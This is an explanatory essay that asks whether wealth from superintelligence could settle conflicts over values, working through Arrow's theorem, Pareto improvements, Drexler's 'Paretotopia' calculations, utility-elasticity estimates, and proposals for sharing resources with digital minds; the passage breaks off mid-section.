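# Can Abundance from Superintelligence Settle Conflicts over Whose Values Count?

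## What is the conflict that abundance is supposed to dissolve?

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that far outperforms people at nearly every kind of thinking. Some writers expect it to make the world vastly richer, perhaps a thousand times richer. A few of them conclude that nearly everyone could then gain at once, and nobody would need to decide whose values should prevail. The best-known version of this argument is the engineer Eric Drexler's "Paretotopia". It addresses a problem much older than computers, which is how to act on behalf of people who want different things.

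### Three people and a valley

Suppose a powerful AI controls an empty valley and must act for three people. Ana's first choice is to leave the valley wild, her second is a town, and her last is a monastery. Ben prefers a town, then a monastery, then wilderness. Chloe prefers a monastery, then wilderness, then a town.

The AI needs an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns many people's differing preferences or values into one collective choice. Majority voting is the obvious candidate. Ana and Chloe prefer wilderness to a town, so wilderness beats the town. Ana and Ben prefer a town to a monastery, so the town beats the monastery. But Ben and Chloe prefer a monastery to wilderness, so the monastery beats wilderness. These majority preferences form a cycle, so whatever the AI picks, two of the three people would prefer the same alternative.

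Voting in rounds breaks the circle, but it lets whoever sets the order decide the result. If the first vote is between wilderness and the town, wilderness wins and then loses to the monastery, which is Chloe's first choice. If the first vote is between the town and the monastery, Ana gets her first choice in the second round, and the remaining order gives Ben his. Giving two points for a first choice and one for a second leaves all three options tied on three points. A lottery treats everyone equally before the draw, but it gives a passing wish the same chance as a lifelong vocation, and somebody still ends up with the option he or she likes least.

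A cleverer rule won't solve the AI's problem. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, every rule that works from rankings alone has some defect of this sort. Suppose a rule must accept any set of rankings, always produce a consistent collective ranking, follow the group wherever it is unanimous, and order any two options by looking only at how people order those two. The only rules that meet all four conditions copy one person's ranking and ignore everyone else's.

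Rankings leave out how much each person cares, so the AI might ask for scores from 0 to 10 and add them up.

| | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilderness | 10 | 0 | 5 | 15 |
| Town | 6 | 10 | 0 | 16 |
| Monastery | 0 | 2 | 10 | 12 |

The town wins, but Chloe may object that her 10 stands for her whole religious life and Ben's 10 for a decent business opportunity. If her scores count double, the monastery wins with 22. If Ana's count double instead, the valley stays wild with 25. Watching how the three behave will not reveal the right weights, because doubling all of one person's scores would not change that person's choices. People do make rough comparisons between people, such as judging that one person's broken leg is worse than another's stubbed toe, but these are little help when the totals are 16 and 15. And once the three know that the AI is adding up scores, each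 has a reason to exaggerate.

### Changes that nobody opposes

All this trouble goes away in one situation. Suppose the AI can carry out four larger plans, and each person scores the plans and the status quo on a private scale.

| | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Plan 1 | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| Plan 2 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Plan 3 | 6 | 9 | 5 |
| Plan 4 | 12 | 10 | 1 |

A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off, as each person judges it. Plans 1, 2 and 3 are all Pareto improvements. Plan 4 is not, even though its scores have the highest sum, because Chloe drops from 2 to 1. The Pareto frontier is the set of outcomes where nobody can gain unless someone else loses. Plan 1 is not on the frontier, because switching to plan 2 would help Ana and Chloe without making Ben worse off. The other three plans are on it, including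 plan 4, so an outcome can be on the frontier and still leave somebody worse off than before.

Multiplying every number in Chloe's column by a hundred would change nothing in the last paragraph except the remark about the sum. Each person's scores are compared only with that person's other scores, so no exchange rate between people is needed. It also matters little which rule the AI follows. Between the present and plan 2, a majority vote would pick plan 2, as would adding up scores or letting Ana, Ben or Chloe decide alone. People who disagree bitterly about the right aggregation rule don't have to resolve that disagreement here, because every remotely sensible rule gives the same answer. The choice between plans 2 and 3 remains open, but even the person who loses out in that choice ends up better off than at present.

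In *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, the American philosopher John Rawls (1999) looked for principles of justice that everyone could accept. He thought that if people knew all the facts about their own position, a demand for unanimity would settle "only a few rather obvious cases". He therefore imagined them choosing principles behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their class, their talents or even their idea of a good life, so that none of them could hold out for terms that favoured themselves. The argument from abundance leaves everyone fully informed and changes the stakes instead. It is a bet that, with enough wealth to hand out, people could agree unanimously on most of the cases that matter.

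Every judgement about who gains also needs a baseline against which to measure gains and losses. This is usually the present situation, and the choice of baseline can affect how much each side gets. Rawls discusses an example from a 1955 book by the philosopher R. B. Braithwaite, in which two musicians, Matthew and Luke, must divide up their evenings. Matthew, a trumpeter, would rather both of them played at once than neither, while Luke, a pianist, would rather have silence. If talks fail and both men play, Matthew minds less, so he can hold out for more, and Braithwaite's calculation gives him 26 evenings to Luke's 17. Rawls adds that if Matthew had been a jazz drummer who did not care whether Luke played, the same reasoning would have let him play whenever he liked. Rawls thought the reasoning lacked a starting point "acceptable from a moral point of view".

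The same is true of the table above. If Chloe scores the present at 2 because Ana and Ben took her land last year, then plan 1, which raises her to 3, is a Pareto improvement but poor justice. Compared with the year before, when she might have scored 7, none of the four plans would be a Pareto improvement. Requiring unanimity lets the AI do without an aggregation rule, but someone still has to choose the starting point for comparison.

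### An old hope

In *Of Justice*, a section of his 1751 *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals*, the philosopher David Hume imagined a world where nature gives everyone "whatever his most voracious appetites can want". The weather makes clothes unnecessary, wild plants are delicious, and nobody has to plough or sail. Hume thought the other social virtues would flourish there, but justice "would never once have been dreamed of". If I can replace whatever you take from me by stretching out my hand, there is no point in calling it mine. He noted that people already leave air and water in common where these are plentiful, and that in a country with abundant land and little water, they may establish property in water and none in land. He thought extreme want also makes people disregard property. After a shipwreck, people grab a floating plank no matter who owns it, and Hume saw nothing wrong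 with that.

This is the purest statement of the idea that plenty removes conflict, but it is narrower than it first appears. By justice Hume meant chiefly the rules of property and contract, so he showed only that those rules would be useless amid plenty. He also assumed a good deal about life in his paradise. People's appetites can be filled, and anything taken from them has an equally good substitute within reach. Their natural beauty surpasses all ornament, so they have little reason to outdo one another in dress, and they spend their days on poetry, conversation and friendship. Hume noted that the poets' golden age was free of avarice, ambition and cruelty, which he considered a greater advantage than its rivers of milk and wine.

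Hume recognized that greater generosity would be a separate change from abundance. He argued that if every person cared for every other as for himself, property would be pointless even in a world as poor as the real one, much as it tends to lapse between husband and wife. In the earlier *Treatise of Human Nature*, in a passage reprinted under the title *Justice and Property*, he had named both conditions, "extensive generosity" and "perfect abundance". Technology might supply the abundance, but it is much less clear where the generosity would come from, so it matters a good deal whether abundance alone can dissolve the conflict.

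Karl Marx combined the two conditions again in *Critique of the Gotha Programme* (1875). He was attacking German socialists who wanted a "fair distribution" of what workers produce, and he thought any standard of fairness would go wrong. Suppose a society pays everyone according to hours worked. One worker is stronger than another and can work longer. One has several children to feed and another has none. The equal standard then produces unequal lives because it treats people only as workers. This is close to the trouble with the valley, where each rule looks impartial but suits some people better than others. Marx expected an early communist society to tolerate this defect. Only in a "higher phase", when "all the springs of co-operative wealth flow more abundantly", could it stop measuring work and give to each according to his needs.

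Abundance is only one of Marx's conditions for the higher phase of communism, however. The division of labour must also have stopped enslaving people, the opposition between mental and physical work must have disappeared, and people must have come to want work for its own sake. Like Hume's golden age, Marx's communism assumes different people as well as more goods.

### Growth in place of redistribution

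A more modest version of the hope took hold after the Second World War, and governments tried it. It requires economic growth but no change of heart. Suppose the richer half of a country has 60 units of income and the poorer half has 40. If the total stays the same, raising the poorer half to 50 takes 10 from the richer half, who will resist. If the total grows to 120, the poorer half can rise to 50 and the richer half to 70. Both halves gain, and the gap between them is still 20.

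Henry Wallich, a Yale economist who later became a governor of the US Federal Reserve, said, "Growth is a substitute for equality of income." He argued that as long as there was growth there was hope, and that hope made large differences in income tolerable. Pickett, Wilkinson and de Vogli (2014) quote this remark in *Equality, Sustainability and Wellbeing* and argue that, if so, equality can also substitute for growth, because people buy many things to keep up with those above them.

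In *The politics of productivity*, the historian Charles Maier (1977) describes how American planners set out to rebuild Western Europe and Japan by turning political disputes into problems of output. They wanted, in his words, "to adjourn class conflict for a consensus on growth". He writes that the policy apparently worked for almost two decades, while growth rates stayed high, but he leaves open whether another approach would have brought more equality. Matthias Schmelzer (2016), a historian who supports the movement for shrinking rich economies, is more critical in *Undoing the Ideology of Growth*. He argues that the pursuit of growth turned conflicts over distribution into "apparent win-win situations" for economists to manage, and that questions about what a society values and what a good life looks like dropped out of politics unanswered.

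Schmelzer is a partisan and understates the achievement, since people did get two decades of rising wages and comparative social peace. But "adjourn" does seem the right word, because the argument over shares came back when growth slowed in the 1970s, which suggests that the good years had postponed it. In Hume's account people are at peace because they have enough, whereas in Wallich's they are at peace because they expect more next year. The difference matters for any forecast about superintelligence, because a society that became enormously rich and then stopped growing would lose the peace Wallich describes while keeping its wealth.

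### Means, rank and ends

Rawls adopted nearly all of Hume's account. He wrote that questions of justice arise when people press conflicting claims "under conditions of moderate scarcity", and that without such conditions there would be no more occasion for justice than for physical courage in a world without danger. His account also depends on a conflict of interests, which need not be selfish. Interests include whatever a person's plan of life aims at, and the ideals of saints and heroes can be "as irreconcilably opposed as any other interests". Rawls called these conflicts the most tragic of all. A community of saints who all served one common ideal would have no disputes about justice. Their agreement is what prevents disputes, since nothing in the example requires them to be rich. In his later work, Rawls treated the variety of religious and philosophical outlooks in modern societies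 as "effectively permanent", according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls (1921—2002)*.

Hume found the same thing in English history, among the religious fanatics of the civil wars, who supposed "that saints alone inherit the earth". Their dispute was about who had the right to rule, so a better harvest would have done little to settle it.

There are at least three kinds of conflict, and more wealth affects each differently. In a conflict over means, people want resources that more production could supply. In a conflict over rank, they want to stand above others, or want something that only those who do can get. In a conflict over ends, they disagree about what the world should be like, including the parts that belong to other people.

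If Ana, Ben and Chloe each receive ten valleys instead of one, the effect on their conflict depends on what each wanted. If Ana wanted a forest to walk in, she has it, and her quarrel with Ben is over. If Ben wanted to own more land than the other two, he is no closer to that, and a hundred valleys each would not help him. If Chloe believes that God forbids towns in any valley, Ben now has more places to build the towns she objects to. Real disputes usually mix these three kinds of conflict, and people's stated reasons do not always show which kind they are in. Ana may call the forest sacred but happily accept another of the same size. Ben may say he needs land when he minds that Ana has more. Asking what each would accept as a substitute is usually more informative than relying on the reasons they give.

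## How does the argument from abundance work?

Drexler's argument is mainly about conflicts over means. If resources grew enough, he reasons, anyone who fought for a larger share would have little to gain by winning and much to lose. Even selfish and hostile parties would then prefer to divide the new wealth in a way they could all accept. Drexler's argument requires only that people recognize their own interest in time, whereas Hume's golden age and Marx's communism both needed kinder or changed people.

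Drexler (2018) presented this argument in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, a series of graphs shown to a London audience of effective altruists, people who try to work out how to do the most good. He published an essay version under the same title in his newsletter, AI Prospects, in August 2024, and made the argument part of a larger plan in the newsletter's *Framework for a Hypercapable World* in January 2026. "Paretotopia" began as his label for the region of the graphs where every party gains enormously. In the essay, he applies the idea to any reachable future that a wide range of people today would strongly prefer and that would leave almost nobody worse off.

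### Two parties and a growing total

Suppose A and B, who might be two people, companies or states, each hold 0.5 of everything there is. While the total stays at 1, any gain for A is an equal loss for B.

If the total grows by half, to 1.5, both can gain, since an equal split would give each of them 0.75. Growth of that size takes about twelve years at 3.5% a year, which Drexler gives as the usual pace of world growth. But A could get 1.35 by taking 90% of the total, which would leave B with 0.15, less than a third of what B started with. Growth on this scale makes a deal possible but doesn't remove the reason to fight. If the total instead grows to 1,000, A's 90% still leaves B with 100, or two hundred times what B has today.

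To compare these outcomes, Drexler needs to measure what extra resources are worth. He relies on diminishing marginal utility, which means that each extra unit of a resource tends to be worth less to a person than the one before. Specifically, he assumes logarithmic utility, so every doubling is worth the same. Going from $100,000 to $200,000 is worth as much as going from $100 million to $200 million. In natural logarithms a doubling is worth 0.69, which gives the following gains and losses.

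| | Total grows to 1.5 | Total grows to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal split: gain to each | 0.41 | 6.91 |
| A takes 90%: gain to A | 0.99 | 7.50 |
| A takes 90%: gain to B | −1.20 | 5.30 |

With 50% growth, taking 90% more than doubles A's gain. With thousandfold growth it adds less than a tenth.

Drexler next argues that "greed brings risk", because B will probably resist and A may fail. Suppose A can either accept the equal split for certain or try for 90%, and that a failed attempt leaves A with the 0.5 it has now. With 50% growth, trying is better for A on average if its chance of success is above 41% (0.41 divided by 0.99). With thousandfold growth, the chance has to be above 92%. Few attempts at domination start with odds like that, so A does better to aim for something that looks "at least reasonably fair" to everyone else.

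### What a failed grab has to cost

In both columns of the table, A gains 0.59 more by taking 90% than by taking half, so growth doesn't make the bigger share less valuable to A. But growth raises what A stands to lose by trying to take that share, from 0.41 to 6.91. The argument therefore works only if A loses the growth itself when the attempt fails.

A failed bid for a larger share would often leave the growth intact. Suppose that failure just reverses the roles, so that A ends up with 10% of the new total and B with 90%. Then A should try whenever its chance of success is above 73%, however large the growth is. A war between nuclear powers could destroy the growth for both sides, and Drexler's own example of the harm conflict might do is global destruction. A company that lobbies for a larger share of the proceeds from AI runs no such risk, because it will still be rich if it loses the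 vote. The argument therefore gives much stronger reasons not to start a war over the new wealth than to stop haggling over it.

The argument is stronger if failure would be disastrous, but only modestly. If a failed grab left A with a hundredth of its present holdings, the required chance of success would rise from 92% to 95%.

Abundance makes A less willing to grab, but it also makes B less willing to resist, and B's resistance was what made grabbing risky. Suppose A demands 90% of the thousandfold total, and B can either give in or fight for an equal split at the risk of leaving both where they are today. B gains 5.30 for certain by giving in and 6.91 by winning the fight, so fighting makes sense only if B expects to win at least 77% of the time. With 50% growth, giving in would leave B poorer than now, so B would resist at any odds. People do sometimes refuse an insulting offer at great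 cost to themselves, and A can't be sure that B won't. Still, two parties who only calculate might settle on a very lopsided division that neither thinks worth a fight. Drexler can accept this up to a point, since he asks only for "some reasonable division of gains" and remarks that someone could take a large share while everyone else still came out far ahead.

### How much Drexler claims

He is fairly modest about the conclusion. In the January 2026 essay he writes that radical abundance "can't eliminate competition, but can blunt incentives for existential gambles". He was bolder in 2018. He wanted policies that the US military, the Chinese Communist Party and billionaires would accept and that would also make the rural poor well off. He expected that fighting over resources in the South China Sea would come to "look absurd". None of this required equalizing wealth. He pictured billionaires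 still at the top, building starships, and the global poor still at the bottom, with only orbital spacecraft, and he told his audience he was serious.

Drexler makes most of his concessions in the 2024 essay in AI Prospects. He says that counting resources captures only one facet of a complex reality. He grants that the value people place on relative status can limit how far their goals align, and that the value they place on power over others "remains problematic". He also thinks that tribal wars over land shaped humanity, and that conflicts over religion, ethnicity and old grievances have since become self-sustaining. Even if competition for resources vanished tomorrow, he says, its effects would persist indefinitely. He therefore expects abundance to relieve mainly conflicts over means, rather than conflicts over rank or ends.

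In a footnote, Drexler also sets aside whether any realistic future is, taken as a whole, preferable to the present. He calls this a moot point, and he expects deep disruption of human affairs in every scenario of great technological capability. He can set the question aside because his subject is how resources affect people's incentives. But a Pareto improvement has to leave people better off in their own judgment, all things considered. A fisherman whose trade and village disappear may not think that a thousandfold income makes up for them, and the table would not show that loss.

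In the table, B gains 5.30 from owning 100 units, which assumes that B is safe from a neighbour who owns 900. Drexler treats security as a further condition that abundance does not satisfy. "Radical abundance addresses motivation; it doesn't address security," he writes in 2026. He argues that someone with vast resources doesn't threaten you unless he uses them against you, and that advanced technology could make defence much stronger than attack.

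### How quickly wants fill up

The figures so far assume logarithmic utility. Drexler adds that some desires are satisfied faster than this implies, and that many people can use an information good such as software at the same time without depriving each other of it. Other desires may be satisfied more slowly. The next table repeats the calculation for four kinds of utility, where *c* is the amount a party holds. It gives the risk of failure above which A should take the equal split, again assuming that failure leaves A where it is today.

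| Utility | Elasticity | 50% growth | Thousandfold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| *c* (linear) | 0 | 71% | 44% |
| √*c* | 0.5 | 65% | 26% |
| ln *c* | 1 | 59% | 8% |
| −1/*c* | 2 | 47% | 0.04% |

The shape of the utility curve moderately affects how much risk someone will accept when growth is 50%, but almost entirely determines it when growth is thousandfold. For someone whose utility is −1/*c*, an equal split covers 99.9% of the distance from his current utility to its upper limit, so he would be foolish to run any noticeable risk for the rest. Someone with linear utility values the last unit as much as the first, so he will gamble whenever his odds are much better than even. The largest risk of losing he will accept stays at 44% however rich the world becomes, while for someone with logarithmic utility it drops to 4% if growth is millionfold.

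The second column gives what economists call the elasticity of marginal utility, which is the percentage by which an extra pound loses value to a person when his consumption rises by 1%. Governments need this number to decide how much to spend now to benefit future people who will be richer, so economists have put a lot of work into estimating it.

Groom and Maddison (2018), in *New Estimates of the Elasticity of Marginal Utility for the UK*, used four kinds of evidence from people's behaviour. The first was income tax. If governments set tax rates so that everyone makes an equal sacrifice, the rates on high incomes show how quickly society thinks extra money loses value as people get richer. The other three were how households shift spending between years when interest rates change, how they budget for goods such as food, and how much insurance they buy. Pooling these four results with an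 earlier estimate from surveys of well-being gave an elasticity of 1.5, with a margin of error that excludes 1, the value for logarithmic utility. At 1.5, a 0.8% risk of failure should be enough to deter A.

Havranek (2013) gathered 2,735 estimates from 169 studies of how readily people move consumption from one year to another. He found that researchers tend not to report results that are negative or statistically weak, which inflates the average. After correcting for this, he put the figure for people who own assets at 0.3 to 0.4. In the standard model, the elasticity of marginal utility is the inverse of that figure, so it would be about 3. At that value, A should refuse even a one-in-a-million risk.

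Surveys of life satisfaction suggest a lower elasticity. The economist Betsey Stevenson has found that satisfaction rises linearly with the logarithm of income, with a similar slope in rich and poor countries. In *What Is There to Fear in a Post AGI World*, she reports no clear income at which satisfaction stops rising, but adds that this doesn't prove there will never be one. Her result corresponds to an elasticity of 1 if each point on the surveys' ten-point scale represents the same change in utility.

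Estimates of the elasticity vary widely. The earlier figures that Groom and Maddison list include ranges of 0.5 to 4 and 1 to 10. They also cite a survey of more than 200 experts on discounting, in which the average estimate was 1.3 and the median was 1. But almost no one who has measured ordinary people's wants puts the elasticity close to zero. If these numbers held at a thousand times today's wealth, Drexler's logarithmic assumption would be cautious, and his argument would be stronger than he makes it.

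There are good reasons to doubt that they would hold. In *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, the economist Philip Trammell illustrates one with the Golden Horde, a successor to Genghis Khan's empire, which he imagines as having a single consumer good, the horse. The Horde's economists would have found that each extra horse adds less to well-being, which approaches a ceiling. Yet a middle-class American today seems better off than anyone could be with any number of horses and nothing else. Trammell explains that the Horde's economists would have measured the ceiling for horses and mistaken it for the ceiling for everything. In an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Growth models and new goods* (2023), he also argues that people can tire quickly of extra consumption today and still have good reason to save, because money will be worth more to them once there are new products to buy.

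In Trammell's model, a person spreads his spending evenly over all existing products and gets less from each additional amount of any one product. If the number of products grows as fast as his spending, he never buys more of any one product, so an extra dollar stays just as valuable. This can greatly change Drexler's results. Suppose that satisfaction from each product follows the −1/*c* curve, and that A currently buys twice the amount at which a product starts to be worth having. With today's products, thousandfold growth makes a risk of 0.04% enough to stop A. If the range of products also grows a thousandfold, stopping A takes a risk of 31%, or 5% if A already buys ten times the minimum amount.

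A thousandfold increase in the range of products is an extreme assumption. Trammell points out that a loaf twice the size of the old one doesn't raise the ceiling, because anyone could have bought two of the old ones. Only products that no quantity of older ones could replace raise it. But a superintelligence that made the world rich would presumably invent new products as well as make more of the existing ones, and some of the new ones, such as a treatment for ageing, would raise the ceiling.

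Another problem is that people buy different things as they grow richer. In *Convergence and Compromise* (Forethought, 2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that people who become enormously rich will spend most of their additional wealth on the wants that are slowest to be satisfied. Some of those wants may be linear, meaning that each additional unit is worth as much to the person as the last. Examples are a moral wish to create as many happy lives as possible and a collector's wish to own more galaxies. We can learn little about either wish from how a household divides its budget between food and everything else.

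The people in these studies were British taxpayers and insurance policyholders, while Drexler most needs to persuade general staffs and ruling parties. Nobody has used a tax schedule to estimate how quickly the value a state places on additional power falls as it gains more.

### One large step

The argument relies heavily on another footnote in the essay, where Drexler asks the reader to imagine someone who receives $100,000 a year for personal consumption. In one scenario, this may rise to $200,000. In another, he is about to become hugely rich and may receive either $100 million or $200 million. Under logarithmic utility, the doubling adds the same amount of utility in both scenarios. Drexler thinks most people would care far more about the first doubling, and surely he is right. He concludes that the value of an outcome depends on one's situation when evaluating it, and that his argument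 requires decision-makers to face "in effect a single-step decision" about a very large expansion.

Thousandfold growth can discourage a grab or leave it tempting, depending on whether people decide about it all at once or in stages. Growth of that size takes about ten doublings. If A and B settle everything beforehand, A needs a 92% chance of success before a grab is worthwhile. Suppose instead that they start level and face a new contest at each doubling, and that a failed grab loses A only that round's growth. A then needs just a 54% chance each time. If only a single year of growth at 3.5% is at stake, A needs less than a 6% chance.

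Much of the 2018 talk is about preparation because Drexler's parties have to believe in the expansion before it arrives. He admits that serious policy-makers can't discuss it yet, so he proposes that analysts and unofficial diplomats draft agreements in advance, framed in terms of possibilities that already sound plausible, such as cheap solar power and widespread automation. Governments would then have a worked-out alternative ready when the old assumptions collapse under what he calls "a hard shove" from reality.

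It also exposes a weakness, because people won't keep seeing things as they do today. Once A owns 500 units, A gets used to having 500, and under logarithmic utility the next doubling is again worth 0.69. Trammell describes economic models that work this way. If your consumption suddenly tripled, you would hardly know what to do with the money, but you can expect to develop expensive tastes over time, and everyone you compare yourself with may be getting richer too. An agreement made today would therefore have to bind people even after their outlook had changed.

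MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue that timing matters, for a slightly different reason. Their example uses Nash bargaining, a rule that multiplies together each side's gain over having no deal and selects the deal with the largest product. The people in the example have some wants that are quickly satisfied and one that never is. If they bargain now, they may get most of what they want just from the goods that satisfy them quickly. If they bargain once they are rich, those wants are already satisfied, and only the insatiable one is left to bargain about.

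To see how large the effect can be, suppose Dora and Emil must divide 1,000 units of future wealth, and neither gets anything unless they agree. Dora values each of her first 10 units at 1,000 points, because they would give her health, comfort and safety. She values each further unit at 1 point. Emil values every unit at 1 point.

| | Dora | Emil |
|---|---|---|
| They bargain now | 10 units, 10,000 points | 990 units, 990 points |
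| They bargain after Dora has her first 10 units | 505 units, 10,495 points | 495 units, 495 points |

If they bargain now, Dora gets 91% of the points she would get from owning everything, and Emil gets 99% of his. This looks like a very good compromise, since a division of goods can hardly come closer to satisfying everyone. If they wait until Dora has her 10 units, they split the remaining 990 equally, and Emil gets half of what he would have had under the early agreement.

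A less kind description of the deal is that Dora accepts 1% of the future because she is poor and has urgent needs, while Emil gets the other 99% because he isn't in a hurry. If Dora were confident that her 10 units would arrive anyway, she would be wise to wait. This resembles the case of Matthew and Luke, where the man who minded a breakdown less got more evenings. The early deal makes both Dora and Emil much better off than they are now, which is all that a Pareto improvement requires, but Dora's grandchildren might well want to reopen it.

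A footnote in Forethought's *Better Futures*, the collected series to which the essay belongs, gives a kinder reason for agreeing early. People don't yet know what they would value after long reflection, so they are behind a natural version of the veil of ignorance that Rawls had to imagine. They may therefore be willing to commit to a fair process for working out their values. They may be less willing once they have reflected and know which side they are on.

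### Who expects growth on this scale?

Drexler uses thousandfold growth as an illustration, and he says his work is about preparing for possibilities rather than predicting them. Growth on that scale would take two centuries at 3.5% a year, or about 26 years at 30% a year, a rate that some economic models produce once AI can do everything human workers can.

The case for a very fast rise begins with research. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, estimate that the amount of thinking AI systems do for research is growing by at least 25 times a year, while the human contribution grows by about 4%. They expect AI's contribution to overtake the human one within two decades and keep rising. Even allowing for slow experiments and scarce equipment, they think a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade is more likely than not. Robots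 would then build factories, power plants and more robots, so a shortage of human labour would no longer limit production. A century of growth at 3.5% a year multiplies output about 31 times, so a thousandfold rise would need two such centuries. In their later essay for Forethought, they expect those who run society to become "millions or even billions of times richer" than people are today.

Economists and professional forecasters expect much less. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert gives a one-in-ten chance that advanced economies will be growing by 10% a year or more in 2050. Even at 10% a year, a thousandfold increase would take more than seventy years. Some economists in the institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* pointed out that no developed economy has ever sustained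 double-digit growth. Others mentioned how long it takes to build power plants, data centres and robot factories, and how slowly businesses adopt new tools.

*The missing half of AI futurism debates* (July 2026), by the research group Epoch AI, divides the usual argument into two parts. The first is that AI will improve very rapidly once it automates AI research, which Epoch finds quite plausible. The second is that a huge population of brilliant AI workers would then quickly produce technologies such as molecular manufacturing. Epoch thinks almost nobody on either side has worked through this second part. How long a technology takes depends on how hard it is to build, as well as on how clever its builders are. Epoch proposes choosing a specific technology, stating exactly what AI workers and machines are available, and estimating the time and resources needed.

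Epoch's researchers could think of only one public example. Damon Binder designed a minimal solar power system for an economy with plenty of robot labour and calculated that it could double in size within weeks. Ten such doublings would multiply the energy supply a thousandfold in well under two years if nothing else ran short. This is encouraging for Drexler, who has long named cheap solar energy as a route to abundance, but the calculation covers only one industry. Epoch's researchers also warn that gross domestic product may be a poor guide to what people care about. They note that its measured growth rate could even fall under full automation while the economy was growing explosively in every intuitive sense.

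Drexler's argument doesn't need the full thousandfold increase. With logarithmic utility and a failed grab that leaves A where it is today, A would need an 89% chance of success for a grab to be worthwhile if the increase were hundredfold, and 80% if it were tenfold. The argument does require the parties to expect the growth. A general who gives it a one-in-ten chance has little reason to plan around it, even if it is coming.

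## Which values can be satisfied cheaply, and which never have enough?

So far each party has had a single curve for everything it wants, but most people want several things, in very different amounts. A woman may want a warm house, a cure for her mother's illness, the survival of the Welsh language and as many happy people in the universe as possible. Limited resources would almost fully satisfy the first three wishes, so these are resource-satiable values. Her wish for happy people may be a linear value, in which case no amount will ever be enough. A very rich world could keep Welsh alive by funding some schools, but it is much less clear what it could do about her wish for happy people.

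### A small share of a very large total

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, recommend "epsilon-magnanimity", named after the Greek letter mathematicians use for a very small quantity. They argue that once the economy is large enough, a wide range of resource-satiable values should each receive the tiny fraction of resources needed to satisfy them, even if few people hold them.

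Their main example is a basic income of $40,000 a year for everyone on Earth, at a cost of 5% of world output. For 7.6 billion people this would cost $304 trillion a year, so world output would have to be about $6 quadrillion. In 2017 it was $81 trillion at market exchange rates, or $128 trillion after adjusting for lower prices in poor countries. The economy would have to grow 50- to 75-fold, which is about six doublings. Output per person has doubled roughly every 35 years over the past century, and at that pace six doublings would take about 210 years. The same income would cost two to four times world output today, but less than half of 1% of it after Drexler's thousandfold growth.

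Abundance could satisfy some values without anyone becoming more generous. A poor state that gives 0.1% of its output in foreign aid makes little difference, but an extremely rich one could end world poverty with the same share, and raising its aid to 10% might add little. Bostrom and his co-authors conclude that in such a world the average level of altruism matters less than the chance that there is none.

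They also imagine a planner who cares mostly about what people like to eat and only slightly about animals. While her country is poor, she permits factory farming because it makes meat cheap. As the country grows richer, she eventually bans it. A planner who cared more about animals would do the same, only sooner. Suppose, for example, that humane farming costs each person an extra $100 a year and money has logarithmic utility. Losing $100 hurts someone with an income of $10 million a thousand times less than someone with an income of $10,000. So a planner with a thousandth as much concern for animals would pass the same law once incomes had risen a thousandfold.

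This assumes that the cost stays at $100 while incomes rise, but so far the cost has risen too. In their Forethought essay, MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that factory farming did not exist in 1900, and that by 2025 it was killing more than 70 billion land animals. As people grew richer they bought more meat, so they had more to lose from a ban. Bostrom and colleagues expect engineered meat substitutes to remove the conflict eventually. That may well happen, but then the substitutes will have saved the animals, with little help from the planner's slight concern for them.

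Bostrom and his co-authors offer three reasons for those with power to accept epsilon-magnanimity. Many people alive today would prefer such a future, especially those whose modest wants lose out only because resources are short. It is also a precaution for a ruler who isn't certain of his own values, since a neglected value might turn out to be the right one and honouring it would take almost no resources. And anyone who wants to be generous, or at least accepts a duty "to not be a complete jerk", has a reason to ensure such a future. These are good reasons for most people, but weak ones for a ruler who is sure of his creed and wants every star for it. To address this, the paper proposes spreading influence among many people with different values, or making sure that any single dominant power is at least slightly generous.

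The recommendation covers only values that face "little objection aside from cost-based considerations". This condition excludes many values, including some that are cheap to satisfy. If Chloe wants a monastery, the only objection may be the price. If she wants nobody to build a town in any valley, her wish is even cheaper to grant, since it takes no stone or labour, but Ben will object however rich he is. Even the planner's law may not meet the condition, because a rancher may regard raising cattle as his heritage and refuse any number of free substitutes.

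### Sharing with minds that can use everything

*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) presents the most extreme version of the small share. It discusses conscious computer programs that could get far more well-being than people can from the same resources. Such minds might need very few resources to run, think thousands of times faster than we do and enjoy pleasures that human brains can't. A simple utilitarian, who wants the largest possible total of well-being, would have to give them everything and let humanity die out once it was no longer useful.

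Shulman and Bostrom compare this with giving everything to humans, and with a compromise in which digital minds get 99.99% of all resources and humans get 0.01%. The compromise is about 99.99% as good as the best outcome by the utilitarian's standard, and they suggest it may be at least 90% as good as humans owning everything by an ordinary human standard. The human share would be enormous if people could settle space. Bostrom and his co-authors cite an estimate that between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ stars are within reach. At the lower figure, 0.01% comes to 12,500 stars for each of eight billion people.

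The bargain would be terrible for people if wealth grew much less. If total wealth grew only a thousandfold, a share of 0.01% would leave humanity with a tenth of what it has today. Total wealth would have to grow ten-thousandfold for people just to break even. With logarithmic utility, it would have to grow by a factor of about 10⁴⁰ before the small share gave people 90% of the gain they could get from owning everything. The 90% figure therefore assumes that human wants are satisfied considerably faster than logarithmic utility implies. In a world that was only a thousand times richer, people would do better to ask for 10%, which would make them a hundred times richer than now, while the utilitarian would give up a tenth of his ideal.

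Shulman and Bostrom think it is easier to describe such a compromise than to keep one side from trampling the other later. One difficulty is that digital minds could copy themselves very quickly. A basic income can satisfy each recipient, but no budget can cover an unlimited number of them. If digital minds had the same claim to the income as humans, an equal payment could fall below what a human needs to survive. Shulman and Bostrom call such claims "effectively insatiable". Guaranteeing small shares therefore also requires limiting how many people and minds can claim one, and people disagree deeply about how many there should be.

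### Where the extra money goes

A person can also have linear values that don't affect his spending until he becomes rich. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* (2026) includes a simple model of this. A person who spends *x* dollars on ordinary comforts gets √*x* units of satisfaction. He also has a private project with no upper limit, such as running simulated copies of himself, and each dollar he spends on it adds 0.025 units.

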